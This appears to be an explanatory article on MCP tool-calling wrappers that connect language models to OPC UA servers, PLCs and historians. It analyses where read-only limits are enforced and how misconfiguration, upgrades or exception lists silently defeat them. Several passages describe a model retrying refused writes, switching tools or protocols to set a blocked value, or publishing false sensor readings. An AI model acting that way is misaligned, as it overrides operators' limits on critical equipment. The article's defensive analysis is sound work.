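# Tool-calling interfaces that let language models read and write OPC UA servers, historians and controllers

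## How a language model's tool call reaches a controller

Tool-calling interfaces for industrial control are programs that connect a language model to the equipment that runs a factory, a waterworks or a power station. They present functions of that equipment, such as reading a sensor, changing a target value or editing control logic, as "tools" that the model can call. Vendors, system integrators and hobbyists have published such programs since 2025. Some can only read from the plant and others can also change it, and the difference may be one setting. This matters most in an advisory deployment, where the model should read and recommend while people act. The owner needs to know what the model can read and what it can change, what enforces those limits, and who could alter them.

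### The equipment

In this example, a small pumping station uses two electric pumps to lift water from a ground tank into a tower. One sensor measures the water level in the tower, and each pump motor has a temperature sensor.

A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs the pumps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *programmable logic controller*, defines a PLC as a solid-state control system whose memory users can program with instructions for logic, timing, counting and similar jobs. The PLC works in a loop that doesn't need anyone to watch it. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the general form: a sensor sends a measurement, the controller works out a response from its program and a setpoint (the target value), and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries it out. Here the setpoints are 3 and 5 metres,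 so the PLC starts a pump when the level in the tower falls below 3 and stops it at 5.

A control engineer writes and compiles the PLC's program in an engineering tool, such as Siemens TIA Portal, and then downloads it into the PLC. A download can replace the program itself, whereas a new setpoint changes one number that the program uses.

Operators rarely deal with the PLC directly. They monitor and control the station through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which shows each data point as a named tag, such as `Tower_Level`. In an example from NIST, a control centre polls its field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can also send them new setpoints.

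Readings also go into a historian, a database that keeps time-stamped measurements for years. MITRE's *Data Historian* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on industrial systems, notes that engineers and business analysts commonly need this data from the corporate network, so historians often have services that outside computers can reach. This makes the historian a convenient first place to attach a language model.

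### Tool calling and MCP

A language model only produces output, so it relies on the application around it to carry out tool calls. The application gives the model descriptions of functions, and the model replies with the name of one function and its arguments. The application then arranges for the function to run and returns the result to the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, gives this exchange a common form so that a tool built once can work with many applications.

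The MCP client is the application the person uses, such as Claude Desktop, which holds the conversation and sends the tool calls. (The specification splits it into a "host" and one client per connection, but people usually call the whole application the client.) The MCP server offers the tools. In a plant, the server's core is a wrapper, the code that turns a tool call into a request in an industrial protocol or to a vendor's software. In *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025) call such a program a gateway MCP server, to distinguish it from one that only computes an answer. They used one to trigger a drilling operation from Claude Desktop.

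Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the application and the MCP server receives only what it needs. This is sensible for privacy, but it causes a problem in a plant because a wrapper that receives a request to set the upper tower level to 5.4 metres does not receive the discussion that led to it. Its code therefore cannot check whether an operator asked for the change or the model came up with it.

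An MCP server can run on the user's own computer or somewhere else on a network. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that local servers run under the identity of the local user. To set one up in Claude Desktop, according to a Model Context Protocol guide, the user opens a text file from the application's settings, adds the command that starts the server, and restarts the application. Remote servers need a network path. Claude's custom connectors reach them from Anthropic's cloud, not from the user's machine, and an isolated plant network will block that connection unless someone makes special arrangements.

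### One temperature reading, step by step

Suppose an engineer at the station types "How warm is the motor of pump 2?" The MCP server runs on the engineer's laptop. It has already logged in to an OPC UA server, which is software on or near the PLC that presents the PLC's data and functions in a standard form.

1. The MCP client sends the MCP server a `tools/list` request. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in plain language, and a schema of the arguments it takes. One entry is `read_node`, which takes a single text argument, `node_id`.
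2. The client passes the engineer's question to the model along with these descriptions.
3. The model selects `read_node` and fills in the address of the temperature variable. (It may first have to call a browsing tool to find that address.)
4. The client checks its approval setting for the tool. Depending on the setting, it asks the engineer or goes straight on.
5. The client sends a `tools/call` request, which looks like this without its bookkeeping fields:

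   ```json
   {"method": "tools/call",
    "params": {"name": "read_node",
               "arguments": {"node_id": "ns=2;s=Pump2.MotorTemp"}}}
   ```

6. The wrapper turns the call into an OPC UA Read request. The request names the node, the attribute to return (its value) and the greatest acceptable age of the data.
7. The OPC UA server fetches the value from the PLC, or takes its own recent copy, and returns it with a status code and any timestamps that the request asked for.
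8. The wrapper puts "71.4 °C" into a text result. The client adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes its answer to the engineer.

A `write_node` call would follow the same path, but it would carry a new value as a second argument, and the wrapper would send a different request in the sixth step.

The wrapper's author chooses the age limit in that step, and the model may not be told what it is. Under the standard published by the OPC Foundation, an industry body, a limit of zero requires the OPC UA server to try to get a fresh reading, while the largest permitted limit makes it look for a cached one. If the server cannot meet the limit, the standard has it return its "best effort" value without an error. The engineer's 71.4 °C may therefore be old, and neither the engineer nor the model can tell unless the wrapper passes on the timestamp.

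Errors return to the model along the same path. *Tools* (2026), a section of the Model Context Protocol specification, treats an out-of-range value as an execution error, which the MCP server returns as an ordinary result with an error flag. Clients should pass such errors to the model so that it can adjust its arguments and retry. This is useful when the model has a node's address slightly wrong, but less desirable when an OPC UA server has refused a setpoint, because the error then prompts the model to try another value.

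### What an OPC UA server offers

The OPC Foundation designed OPC UA (Open Platform Communications Unified Architecture) for machines ranging from PLCs on the plant floor to enterprise servers, and individual products may implement only part of it. Each OPC UA server presents its contents as an address space, a network of nodes with references between them. Each node has attributes that hold its data. Nodes include variables, methods that a client can call, and objects that group variables and methods.

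The Foundation's example of an object is a temperature transmitter, consisting of a temperature value, a set of alarm parameters and the corresponding alarm limits. At the pumping station, the motor temperature and its alarm limit may likewise belong to the same object and have addresses of the same form, so a tool that accepts any node address can reach both.

An OPC UA client must open a session before it can use any of this. The server authenticates the user once, when the session opens, and the session keeps those credentials. MCP's July 2026 release removed the opening handshake and protocol-level sessions, so each request now carries its own protocol version and client details (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The wrapper therefore has to connect these separate requests to an OPC UA session. A simple wrapper logs in to the OPC UA server under one account and sends every tool call through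 that session, regardless of which user asked the question.

Within a session the client makes requests through standard services. Five of them matter here.

| Service | Effect | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Returns attributes of nodes, usually current values | Fetch the temperature of motor 2 |
| Write | Sets attributes of nodes | Raise the level at which the pumps stop |
| Call | Runs a method | Start pump 2 |
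| HistoryRead | Returns stored values or events | Fetch last week's tower levels |
| HistoryUpdate | Inserts, replaces or deletes stored values or events | Delete an hour of motor temperatures |

OPC Foundation's *Write* specifies that the service passes the value to the data source, such as a device, and returns only after it has written the value or established that it cannot. Sometimes the OPC UA server can only confirm that an intermediate system received the value, in which case it should return a success code indicating that the write was not verified. One request can carry several values, but the standard does not define the order in which the server processes them. Some writes may succeed while others fail, and the client is responsible for undoing a partial change. If a wrapper uses one request to open a valve and raise a pump's speed, the pump may speed up while the valve stays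 closed.

The status code shows which check stopped a write. `Bad_UserAccessDenied` means the current user lacks permission, `Bad_NotWritable` means the node doesn't allow writes, and `Bad_TypeMismatch` means the value has the wrong data type. `Bad_OutOfRange` means the value is outside the valid range, but the server only enforces limits its developers built in. If they set no limit for the tower, the server will accept 50 metres as well as 5.

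### What counts as a write

For an advisory deployment, it is more useful to define a write as any call that changes the plant, its records or its configuration. Changing a value is the simplest example, and the Write service is only one way to make a change.

A tool that can call any OPC UA method is a write tool, whatever its name, because the Call service handles a method that starts a pump in the same way as one that returns the pump's running hours. The OPC Foundation's *Method Service Set* cautions that methods may control some aspect of plant operations.

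Altering stored history does not move a pump, but people use those records to plan maintenance and investigate faults. According to the OPC Foundation's *HistoryUpdate*, a client can insert, replace or delete historical data, and in some cases a single parameter determines which function a request structure performs. HistoryRead does not change the records. When a result is too long for one reply, the OPC Foundation's *Historical Access specific usage of Services* provides a continuation point that the client can use to fetch the rest.

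Acknowledging an alarm is also a write, though it looks harmless. It records that someone has seen the alarm, and on many systems it silences the horn. If a model acknowledges the high-temperature alarm on motor 2, the operators' screen shows the alarm as acknowledged even though no person has looked at it. In OPC UA, acknowledgement is a method, so a tool with general access to the Call service may be able to acknowledge alarms even if its description doesn't mention them.

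Configuration changes cover alarm limits, tag definitions, which measurements the historian keeps, and user accounts. NIST's list of possible incidents groups unauthorised changes to alarm thresholds with unauthorised commands, because either can damage equipment or endanger life.

Downloading a program comes last. MITRE's *Program Download* describes this as an attacker's technique, but the mechanics are the same for a legitimate engineer. An online edit lets the controller keep running while it takes the new logic, whereas a full download may require the controller to stop first, so that it no longer controls the physical process. Changes made to the project in the engineering tool stay on the engineer's computer until a download transfers them to the PLC.

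### Five places to separate reading from writing

A tool call passes through five points that can each allow a read but block a write, and different people control each one. From the model outwards, they are approval in the MCP client, the list of tools offered, the wrapper's code, the credential's permissions, and the OPC UA server or controller itself.

Approval in the client is the most visible control. The MCP specification recommends that developers always let a person deny a tool call, but does not require it. In Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, organisation owners can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual users cannot override the choice. On Anthropic's developer platform, MCP tools ask for approval by default, but according to Anthropic's documentation, an agent's developer can switch this off with an `always_allow` entry in a configuration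 file. Depending on the product, the user, the organisation's owner or the developer can therefore change this control. The setting also applies to only one client, so it does not carry over when someone connects a different client to the same MCP server.

The MCP server supplies the list of tools, and a model will not normally call a tool that is missing from it. MCP lets the list vary with the caller's authorisation. It also lets tools carry annotations about their behaviour, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server. Many wrappers have a write switch, a setting that hides the functions that change something or refuses calls to them. Whoever administers the MCP server can change this setting. In a local installation, that is often the person chatting with the model, and the switch may be one word in the text file that starts the program. Listing and calling are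 separate requests, so a wrapper that only leaves `write_node` off the list may still run it for a client that sends the name.

The wrapper's code determines which OPC UA services the program can use, and it can include finer checks, such as a list of permitted nodes or a maximum setpoint. It can also ask for confirmation during a call. Since the July 2026 release, an MCP server can answer a call with a request for further input, and the client then repeats the call with the person's reply attached. If a wrapper has no code for Write, Call or HistoryUpdate, no setting can make it write through OPC UA. Its developer, or anyone able to edit or replace the files on the machine, would have to change the program. A package's publisher can also change it if it is installed as in the example in the Model Context Protocol guide, which installs the MCP server by package name and confirms the installation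 automatically.

The next control outward is the credential, which limits everything the wrapper can do. If the account that opens the OPC UA session can only read, a write tool's calls fail with `Bad_UserAccessDenied` regardless of how the model, client and wrapper behave. If the account can write, a deployment with only reading tools depends entirely on the three inner controls to prevent writes. Similarly, Anthropic says that restrictions in Claude can narrow but never widen what a connector's source system permits, and that a custom connector with a shared credential can reach whatever that credential can reach. The administrator of the OPC UA server, SCADA system or historian decides what each account may do, but the person who installs the wrapper chooses which account it uses, and may simply use one they already have.

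The OPC UA server or the controller can also refuse a change regardless of who requests it. A control engineer or server administrator can use the standard's access levels and roles to make a node read-only, and the node then rejects writes even from the most privileged account. This protects only the route through that OPC UA server, so a wrapper that works through the SCADA system or the engineering tool may still reach the PLC. Some PLCs also have a physical key switch, which NIST advises plants to keep in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the controller. Turning the switch requires a person at the cabinet with the key. On most controllers, though, the switch protects the program but not ordinary variables, so it would block a program download but still allow a write that sets a new tower level.

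## Small open-source OPC UA servers, with and without a read-only mode

A developer who publishes as kukapay released opcua-mcp on 25 March 2025, according to Playbooks' directory entry *OPC UA MCP server* (2025). The program is a single Python file of about eight kilobytes that does little besides translate tool calls into OPC UA requests. A wrapper's author controls two of the five places where a deployment can separate reading from writing: the tool list and the wrapper's code. opcua-mcp does not separate reading from writing in either.

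### One connection, five tools

The MCP directory Glama reproduces the source code. The program takes one setting, the environment variable `OPCUA_SERVER_URL`, which holds the OPC UA server's address. If the variable is not set, the program tries port 4840 on its own machine. It opens one OPC UA client at start-up and uses it for every tool call until the program stops.

The five tools read a node, write a node, list a node's children, read several nodes and write several nodes. The code always registers all five and has no setting to exclude any of them. It gives them no annotations, so a client that treats reading and writing tools differently can tell them apart only by their names and descriptions.

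The code sets no user name, certificate or encryption either. python-opcua, the underlying library, opens an anonymous session unless the server address contains a user name and password. The OPC UA server's permissions determine whether an account or an anonymous session can write, so an owner can limit the program to reading by putting a read-only account's credentials in the address, without editing the code. But the library sends the whole address, including the password, in its unencrypted opening message, so anyone who can capture the traffic can read the password.

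### "Set node ns=2;i=3 to 100"

This is one of kukapay's example prompts. Suppose the node holds the level at which the pumping station's pumps stop, currently 5.0 metres.

The model calls `write_opcua_node` with two strings, `ns=2;i=3` and `100`. If the client asks for approval, the person has only these arguments to judge by. Neither gives the node's name or unit, so someone who doesn't recognise the address can't tell whether 100 is a pump speed in per cent or a water level in metres.

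The wrapper then reads the node's current value, which it uses only to decide how to convert the text. If the current value is a decimal number, `100` becomes 100.0. If the current value is a whole number, the text becomes the integer 100. In all other cases, the text is left unchanged. The wrapper then reads the node's data type from the OPC UA server and sends the Write request. Unless the OPC UA server or the PLC's program enforces its own limit, the stop level is now 100 metres, and the pump will keep running because the water never reaches that level.

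That conversion is the only check. The wrapper has the old value of 5.0 but doesn't compare the new one with it, and it has no permitted range, no list of permitted nodes and no confirmation step. Python's number conversion accepts the text `nan` ("not a number"), so a model could send that as a setpoint and only the OPC UA server could reject it. Python also treats true and false as integers, so for an on/off value the wrapper tries to convert the text `true` to an integer and fails. The model gets an error message, but converting `1` works.

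After a successful write, the wrapper returns "Successfully wrote 100 to node ns=2;i=3". It builds this message from the call's arguments and doesn't read the node again, so the message would be the same even if the PLC's program overwrote the value a moment later. If a write fails, the wrapper returns ordinary text that begins "Error writing to node" and doesn't set MCP's error flag.

The tool for writing several nodes has a more serious fault. It writes them one at a time, stops at the first failure and returns only that error, although its description specifies a single request and a status for each node. If a model changes three setpoints and the second write fails, the first setpoint has changed and the third has not, but the model receives only the error for the second. The tool also sends every number as a floating-point value, which an OPC UA server that enforces the declared data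 type will reject for an integer node. The single-write tool has the same problem in another version of the file, which Glama's *opcua-mcp* entry reproduces.

### How two tools became five

The page for version 0.1.0 of *OPC UA MCP Server* on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists two tools, read and write. The repository's later README, in Glama's entry for the server, lists five. Users of the first version get the other three by updating the files, installing the library that the newer code needs and restarting the program. They don't have to enable the new tools or change the client's configuration, because the configuration only names the program to run and the client receives the longer list when it next requests the tools.

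The first version could already write, but the upgrade lets a model do more by itself. Previously, the model needed someone to supply a node's address, or had to guess one. With the browsing tool, it can start at the top of the address space and look for setpoints. With the new write tool, one approval can cover several changes. A client rule that blocks `write_opcua_node` by name doesn't block `write_multiple_opcua_nodes`, unless the client also blocks unreviewed tools.

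A user who checks the documentation may still miss the change. The later README describes the tool that writes several nodes with the words "Read the value of a specific OPC UA node", evidently a copying mistake, though the description in the code, which the model receives, identifies it as a write tool. The PyPI page tells readers to copy the repository instead of installing the package, so someone who has just read about two tools downloads the current files, which have five. Those files won't run at first, because the page has the user install the asyncua library, while the current code needs python-opcua. The maintainers of python-opcua have deprecated it in favour of asyncua, according to Ecosyste.ms' *python-opcua* entry.

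Other publishers have put copies of the program on PyPI. *iflow mcp kukapay opcua mcp* repeats the later README with its mistaken descriptions, and *mseep opcua mcp* lists no tools. Each copy's publisher, not kukapay, controls what its next version contains.

### Method calls in midhunxavier's OPCUA-MCP

midhunxavier, in *OPC UA MCP Server*, offers a similar wrapper in Python and TypeScript and names control of machinery among its uses. The TypeScript version has seven tools, according to the README in Pkg Stats' *OPC UA MCP NPX Server*. Five match kukapay's. A sixth, `get_all_variables`, returns the name, address, current value and data type of every variable outside the OPC UA server's built-in "Server" object, which saves the model the work of browsing.

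The seventh tool, `call_opcua_method`, takes the address of an object, the address of one of its methods and a list of arguments. It works with any method, so the program could still change the plant even if its owner deleted both write tools.

The README's example requests include stopping all motors in emergency mode and starting a batch reactor with a given recipe. In one sample exchange, the model writes `true` to a motor's node, and the result is "Main conveyor motor started successfully". A successful Write shows only that the value arrived. Someone would have to read the motor's speed or current to know that it is turning.

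The only setting in the README for midhunxavier's *Opc Ua Mcp* is the OPC UA server's address, so this program has no read-only mode either. It connects without OPC UA's message security, and the README advises users to add security and authentication before production use. The command in the provided client configuration names the package but no version, so a fresh installation takes the newest release, including any tools the developer has added. Adding a version number would prevent this.

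### The MCP_READ_ONLY setting

A larger program, also called opcua-mcp but written in Go, has a switch that disables writes, which the other two lack. The switch is off by default, so a new installation can write. *OPC-UA MCP Server*, by the program's developer, mwieczorkiewicz, lists 18 tools. The program checks a value's data type before writing it, and when it reconnects to the OPC UA server, it retries reads but not writes.

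Setting `MCP_READ_ONLY=true` removes four tools: `opcua_write`, `opcua_disconnect`, `opcua_subscribe` and `opcua_unsubscribe`. A subscription, which has the OPC UA server send new values at a set interval, changes nothing in the plant but does create something on the server. A client that calls one of the four tools by name anyway gets an error. The mode also leaves out any tool added in a future release until the developer has classified it as read-only, so an upgrade like kukapay's would not extend what the model can write.

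A second variable, `MCP_ALLOWED_TOOLS`, holds a comma-separated list of exceptions. The program adds these tools to the read-only set, and it ignores the variable when read-only mode is off. A misspelt name stops the program at start-up. mwieczorkiewicz's example restores the two subscription tools, but the documented rules don't exclude `opcua_write`. If that tool is listed, the model can write even though `MCP_READ_ONLY` is `true`, so an auditor who checks only `MCP_READ_ONLY` would mistake the installation for read-only.

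The protection can also be lost in other ways without an obvious sign. Environment variables take precedence over the configuration file, so an administrator can set read-only mode in the file and whoever starts the program can switch it off from the command line. The changelog also lists the mode as unreleased, so older copies of the program don't have it. Programs usually ignore variables they don't know, so an older copy would most likely ignore the read-only setting and offer all its tools. It is safer to start the program, check its tool list and try a write against a test server than to rely on the configuration.

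Read-only mode keeps the discovery tools and `opcua_connect`. When the program runs locally, it has no OPC UA connection until the client calls `opcua_connect`, so a model couldn't read anything without it. If the tool accepts an address instead of always using the configured one, the model could also connect to a different OPC UA server. It still couldn't write there, but it could read from equipment that the owner never meant to include. The owner can check whether the tool accepts an address in the argument schema that the program sends to clients. A firewall rule that lets the program reach only one OPC UA server would prevent connections to others.

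Read-only mode doesn't change how the program logs in to the OPC UA server. By default the program connects anonymously and without encryption, and if that session has permission to write, only the program's own check prevents writes in read-only mode. The quick-start instructions have the user start a test OPC UA server, the MCP server and a public internet tunnel, then paste the tunnel's address into Claude as a custom connector. All 18 tools are then available through that address. The configuration tables include a login for the OPC UA server but none for MCP clients, so the address may be all a caller needs. This does no harm with a test server, but a user who swaps in a real OPC UA server and keeps the other settings exposes `opcua_write` to the internet.

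### Fewer tools, or far more

Some developers leave out write tools altogether. Another program with the same title, Glama's *OPC UA MCP Server*, has one tool that reads values and two that search for nodes by name. It accepts a user name and password for the OPC UA server, and none of its documented options adds a write tool. Adding one would require changing the program or installing another beside it. This makes it a better starting point for an advisory deployment than a program with a write switch, because it has no write setting to misconfigure.

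The OPC Foundation's own MCP server, published in preview versions in August and September 2026, offers write tools by default. The Foundation's *OPC UA MCP Server* page describes a choice of "profiles", named sets of tools that the user selects at start-up. The default profile, `full`, includes Write, Call and HistoryUpdate, tools that add and delete nodes in the address space, and tools for commanding robots. The other profiles are smaller, but they are named after subjects such as `diagnostics` and `robotics`, and none is described as read-only. An owner would need to check which tools a profile contains before relying on it.

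An upgrade can also add tools to this program. The recommended command accepts any preview of version 2.0.0. The third preview lacked the tools for machine vision, and the Foundation planned to add them in a later one. A user who keeps the recommended command and the default profile will get these tools once they are added, without choosing to.

| Program | What it can change by default | Setting that prevents this |
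|---|---|---|
| kukapay's opcua-mcp | Values of one or several nodes | None |
| midhunxavier's OPCUA-MCP | Values of nodes, and anything a method can do | None |
| mwieczorkiewicz's opcua-mcp | Value of a node | `MCP_READ_ONLY=true`, with no write tool among the exceptions |
| The read-and-search program | Nothing | Not needed |
| OPC Foundation's preview | Values, stored history, the address space, and anything a method can do | Possibly a smaller profile |

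### Adoption

Public star and download counts are low. Playbooks listed 12 GitHub stars for kukapay's repository in 2025. Enterprise DNA's *kukapay/opcua-mcp* (2026), a directory entry from June 2026, lists 26 and gives 29 October 2025 as the date of the repository's last update. Pkg Stats shows 11 downloads in 2026 for another publisher's copy of midhunxavier's program; the original package is counted separately. The OPC Foundation's three previews had 61, 68 and 36 downloads, in order of release, around the beginning of September 2026.

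None of these numbers shows that a plant uses the software. People use stars as bookmarks, including for projects they have never run. Download counts include automated downloads. For example, the build log of piwheels (2025), a service that automatically compiles Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, shows that it processed kukapay's package on 28 March 2025, three days after release. Download counts can also be too low, because users who follow kukapay's instructions copy the repository, which the package index doesn't count.

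## IndustriConnect: a write switch put to the test

An owner usually has only the developer's description as evidence that a wrapper's write switch works. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) also presents a benchmark of its own MCP servers, called adapters, in which one task attempts a write with the switch off. One co-author, Midhun Xavier, appears to be the developer of midhunxavier's OPCUA-MCP.

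### Ten protocols

IndustriConnect has an adapter for each of ten industrial protocols, with 130 tools in all. Its benchmark covers three adapters: Modbus with 17 tools, MQTT/Sparkplug B with 15 and OPC UA with 7. IndustriConnect describes the other seven, including a 20-tool adapter for Siemens S7 controllers, as scaffolds and does not evaluate them.

Modbus is an old, simple protocol that presents a device as numbered registers, which hold 16-bit numbers, and coils, which hold on/off values. A client can write to coils and "holding" registers, but can only read "input" registers. Ordinary Modbus has no login, so an owner can't give the wrapper a read-only account. Unless a firewall, a gateway or the device itself blocks write requests, the wrapper and the MCP client have to prevent writes on their own. This makes the adapter's write switch more important for Modbus than for OPC UA.

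MQTT works through a broker, a program that receives messages on named topics and passes them to every subscriber. Sparkplug B standardises the messages that industrial devices send this way. Publishing a message is equivalent to a write, but its effect depends on the subscribers. A message on a control topic may start a motor. A Sparkplug data message normally carries a device's own measurements, so a model that publishes one could put a false temperature on the operators' screen and in the historian without affecting the device. One benchmark task publishes a made-up temperature as a Sparkplug data message.

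The OPC UA adapter can browse, read and write nodes, and it can also call methods.

### A refusal the model can recognise

The three adapters return every result with the same four fields. The `success` field records whether the action had the expected outcome, `data` holds any values, `error` gives the reason for a failure, and `meta` records details such as the device's address, the time taken and the number of attempts.

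The reason a write failed determines what the model should do next. Suppose an operator at the pumping station asks a model to lower the pumps' stop level from 5 metres to 4.5, and the write fails. If the value had the wrong data type, the model should correct it and try again. If the connection dropped, the model should read the stop level before doing anything else, because the write may have arrived before the connection failed. If the owner has disabled writes, no other value will work, and the model should tell the operator that the stop level is still 5 metres.

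If a wrapper returns the same vague error in all three cases, the model may keep trying, perhaps with a different tool. Because kukapay's program returns ordinary text without a success flag, the model might also misread a refusal as a success and tell the operator that the pumps will now stop at 4.5 metres.

### The benchmark

Xavier and colleagues ran 870 trials in four suites.

| Suite | What it does | Runs | Reported result |
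|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16 tasks, 30 times each: reads, writes, one refused write, and sequences across protocols | 480 | All passed |
| Fault | 7 tasks with deliberate mistakes, 30 times each | 210 | All returned a structured error |
| Stress | 12 tasks, 10 times each: simultaneous calls, rapid reads and restarts | 120 | The MQTT restart task failed every time |
| Recovery | One outage per adapter, 20 times each | 60 | All three adapters reconnected |

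The runs made 2,820 tool calls, but 1,500 of them came from three stress tasks that each send 50 reads in quick succession. The total is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly the benchmark tests writing.

The adapters and the simulated devices ran on one computer. The Modbus simulator has 100 holding registers for values such as valve position and heater power, and it updates once a second. Raising the heater power raises the simulated temperature. The OPC UA simulator has eight read-only sensor variables, six writable actuator variables and five methods.

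The benchmark ran sequences of tool calls written in advance, without a language model, so the runs are repeatable and a failure points to the adapter or the simulator. It can't measure how often a model would pick the wrong register or misunderstand a request, which the laboratory trials in the next section address.

### What the runs found

In the normal suite, a typical Modbus task took 1.4 milliseconds and a typical OPC UA task took 7.3. Listing every variable on the OPC UA simulator took about 104 milliseconds. Network delay in a plant would add to these times.

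One task changes the simulated plant through all three protocols, with a Modbus write, an OPC UA write and an MQTT control message. The harness, the program that runs the benchmark, completed it in 7.1 milliseconds with sequential calls and 3.7 with parallel calls. IndustriConnect cites the shorter time as confirmation that parallel calls work. In a real plant, parallel calls could also change three pieces of equipment before anyone saw the effect of the first change. A person could intervene only at the client's approval step, before the calls went out.

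The fault suite counts a run as a pass if the adapter returns `success=false` with an error that Xavier and colleagues can classify. All 210 runs passed, but the error classes are less informative than this result suggests. Reading a nonexistent Modbus register gives "protocol error", while reading a nonexistent OPC UA node gives "illegal address". Writing text to a decimal OPC UA node also gives "protocol error". Xavier and colleagues argue that specific classes help a model choose the right correction and give `type_mismatch` as an example, but their results don't show that class for the write with the wrong type. They also don't name the class for a refused write, so it is unclear whether a model could tell a disabled write switch from a faulty request.

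IndustriConnect also states that the stress suite "identified concurrency boundaries", but it doesn't report how many simultaneous calls made an adapter begin to fail. The suite ran at most four simultaneous reads per adapter, plus a task that combined a read with a write, and the paper gives no pass rates for either. An owner who plans to connect several users or agents to one adapter would have to measure its limit.

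The stress failure that they do report concerns reconnection. The harness stopped the MQTT broker, restarted it and waited one second before the next call. The adapter's MQTT library waits at least a second before it first tries to reconnect, and longer after each failed attempt, so it missed the deadline in all ten runs. With three seconds in the recovery suite, it reconnected every time. The OPC UA adapter avoids the problem by checking the connection before each operation and opening a new one if the check fails. (The authors describe the recovery suite as 60 trials in one place and 60 per adapter in another. Only the smaller number fits their total of 870.)

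The stress suite's restart tasks only read from the devices. Writes are harder to recover because if the connection drops after a wrapper sends one, the wrapper can't tell whether the device acted on it. Setting the stop level to 4.5 metres twice does no harm, but repeating a command to add ten litres of chlorine solution doubles the dose. The paper doesn't specify whether the adapters repeat writes automatically, but the `meta` field counts attempts, so a client could check afterwards.

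### One guard out of three

According to Xavier and colleagues, all three adapters have write guards controlled by an environment variable. The harness ran the Modbus adapter both with writes allowed and in read-only mode, but it ran the MQTT and OPC UA adapters only with writes allowed.

| Adapter | Changes that succeeded | Refusals with writes disabled | Other ways to make changes, not in the task list |
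|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Setting a register | 30 of 30 runs | Bulk and masked register writes |
| MQTT/Sparkplug B | Publishing a control message and a temperature | No test | Sparkplug commands |
| OPC UA | Setting a valve position and an on/off value | No test | Method calls |

The Modbus result is good evidence that the switch blocks the write that the benchmark attempted. The 30 repetitions add little, since the same program with the same setting and input should give the same answer each time. Judging by the number of calls, the task ends with the refusal and doesn't read the register back to confirm that it kept its old value. One blocked write also doesn't establish that the switch covers every Modbus tool that can write. It does if the check is in a function that all the write tools share, but if the developers added it to each tool separately, they may have missed one.

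The benchmark shows that the OPC UA adapter can write. In the valve task, the harness successfully set a new position and read it back in all 30 runs. These results don't show whether the OPC UA guard works as well as the Modbus one.

Method calls are a larger gap. The adapter can call methods, but the authors left them out of the tests because the simulator's methods were too unreliable for repeated measurement. The authors don't state whether the OPC UA guard covers methods. If it covers only the Write service, a model could still start pump 2 in a supposedly read-only installation. An owner can check by disabling writes, connecting the adapter to a test OPC UA server and calling a harmless method. The adapter should refuse the call before any request reaches the server.

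The simulator has eight read-only sensor variables, but no task tries to write to one. Administrators need to know whether the adapter or the OPC UA server refused a write, and such a task would show whether the adapter's reply makes this clear.

### Why 65,535 is not a process limit

A Modbus register holds 16 bits, so its largest value is 65,535. In one fault task, the harness tries to write 70,000, and the adapter rejects it with the class "range overflow". This check is useful because some software would instead keep only the lowest 16 bits and store 4,464 without reporting an error. An earlier version of the benchmark accepted either outcome, but Xavier and colleagues tightened it so that an adapter now fails if it doesn't reject the value.

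However, the check only tests whether a number fits in the register. Suppose the pumping station's PLC stores the stop level in centimetres, so that 5 metres is 500. The check would accept 5,000 from a model, which sets the level to 50 metres, far above the top of the tower. It would also accept 5, meant as metres, which sets the level to 5 centimetres, so the pumps stop as soon as they start.

The limits of the register may not match the limits of the number it represents. Many devices use the upper half of the range for negative numbers, so a check for 0 to 65,535 rejects −5 but accepts 65,531, which the device interprets as −5. Some registers are command words, in which each bit starts or stops something different. Every combination of bits is a valid 16-bit number, so the check also accepts one that starts a pump and closes its outlet valve.

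Someone who knows the equipment has to set the process limits, either in the PLC's program or in the wrapper. Glama's *mcp plc core* describes a program with configurable minimum and maximum setpoints, which could reject 50 metres at the pumping station. The same description calls the program "read-only by default" because it makes no writes without an explicit tool call. This doesn't restrict the model, which can write only through tool calls anyway.

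Another Modbus program listed on Glama uses device profiles that give registers names and units. A model can then read a register by name and get a converted value with its unit, which makes the confusion between metres and centimetres less likely. But the program also has a raw write tool that bypasses the profile and takes a device's network address and a register number.

### From the simulator to the plant

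Xavier and colleagues present the simulators as a safe place to develop prompts and checks before connecting an adapter to real equipment. Developers can keep using the same tools when they change the adapter's target, but the write setting also stays the same. If a developer enables writes to experiment with the simulator and later replaces its address with a PLC's, the model will have write access to the plant.

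The variable `MODBUS_WRITES_ENABLED` turns Modbus writes on or off. The IndustriConnect paper doesn't give its default, which matters because people often copy a sample configuration and change only the address. *MCP for the physical world*, a directory of MCP servers for physical equipment, has such a sample for IndustriConnect's Modbus adapter. The sample sets the connection type, address, port and device number but not the write switch, so anyone who copies it gets the default. An owner who wants an advisory deployment should explicitly set the variable to false and attempt a write against the simulator before connecting the PLC. The directory calls its listings "production-ready", but the paper calls IndustriConnect a prototype and claims no evidence from production use.

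Each adapter also has its own write setting. Many PLCs support both Modbus and OPC UA, and a single MCP client can use both adapters in one conversation. If the owner disables writes for Modbus but not for OPC UA, a model whose Modbus write is refused may still be able to set the same value through OPC UA.

IndustriConnect describes these variables as "configuration controls, not authentication". The adapters don't distinguish between users or keep a tamper-evident log of tool calls, so if someone enabled writes for an hour, the adapter would have no reliable record of what the model changed. For production use, the paper recommends role-based permissions for each tool, a log of every write, and human approval for safety-critical writes. It also recommends encrypted connections in which the adapter and the device verify each other's identity, which ordinary Modbus doesn't support.

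## Laboratory trials of models commanding machines through OPC UA

Several trials have let a language model choose both the variable and the value, unlike IndustriConnect's scripted benchmark. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) cites one such trial as evidence that chat interfaces to controllers already exist. In October 2025, Hofmann and colleagues had models change values through OPC UA on a test controller and then on a spray-coating machine.

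### Fifty commands to a Siemens controller

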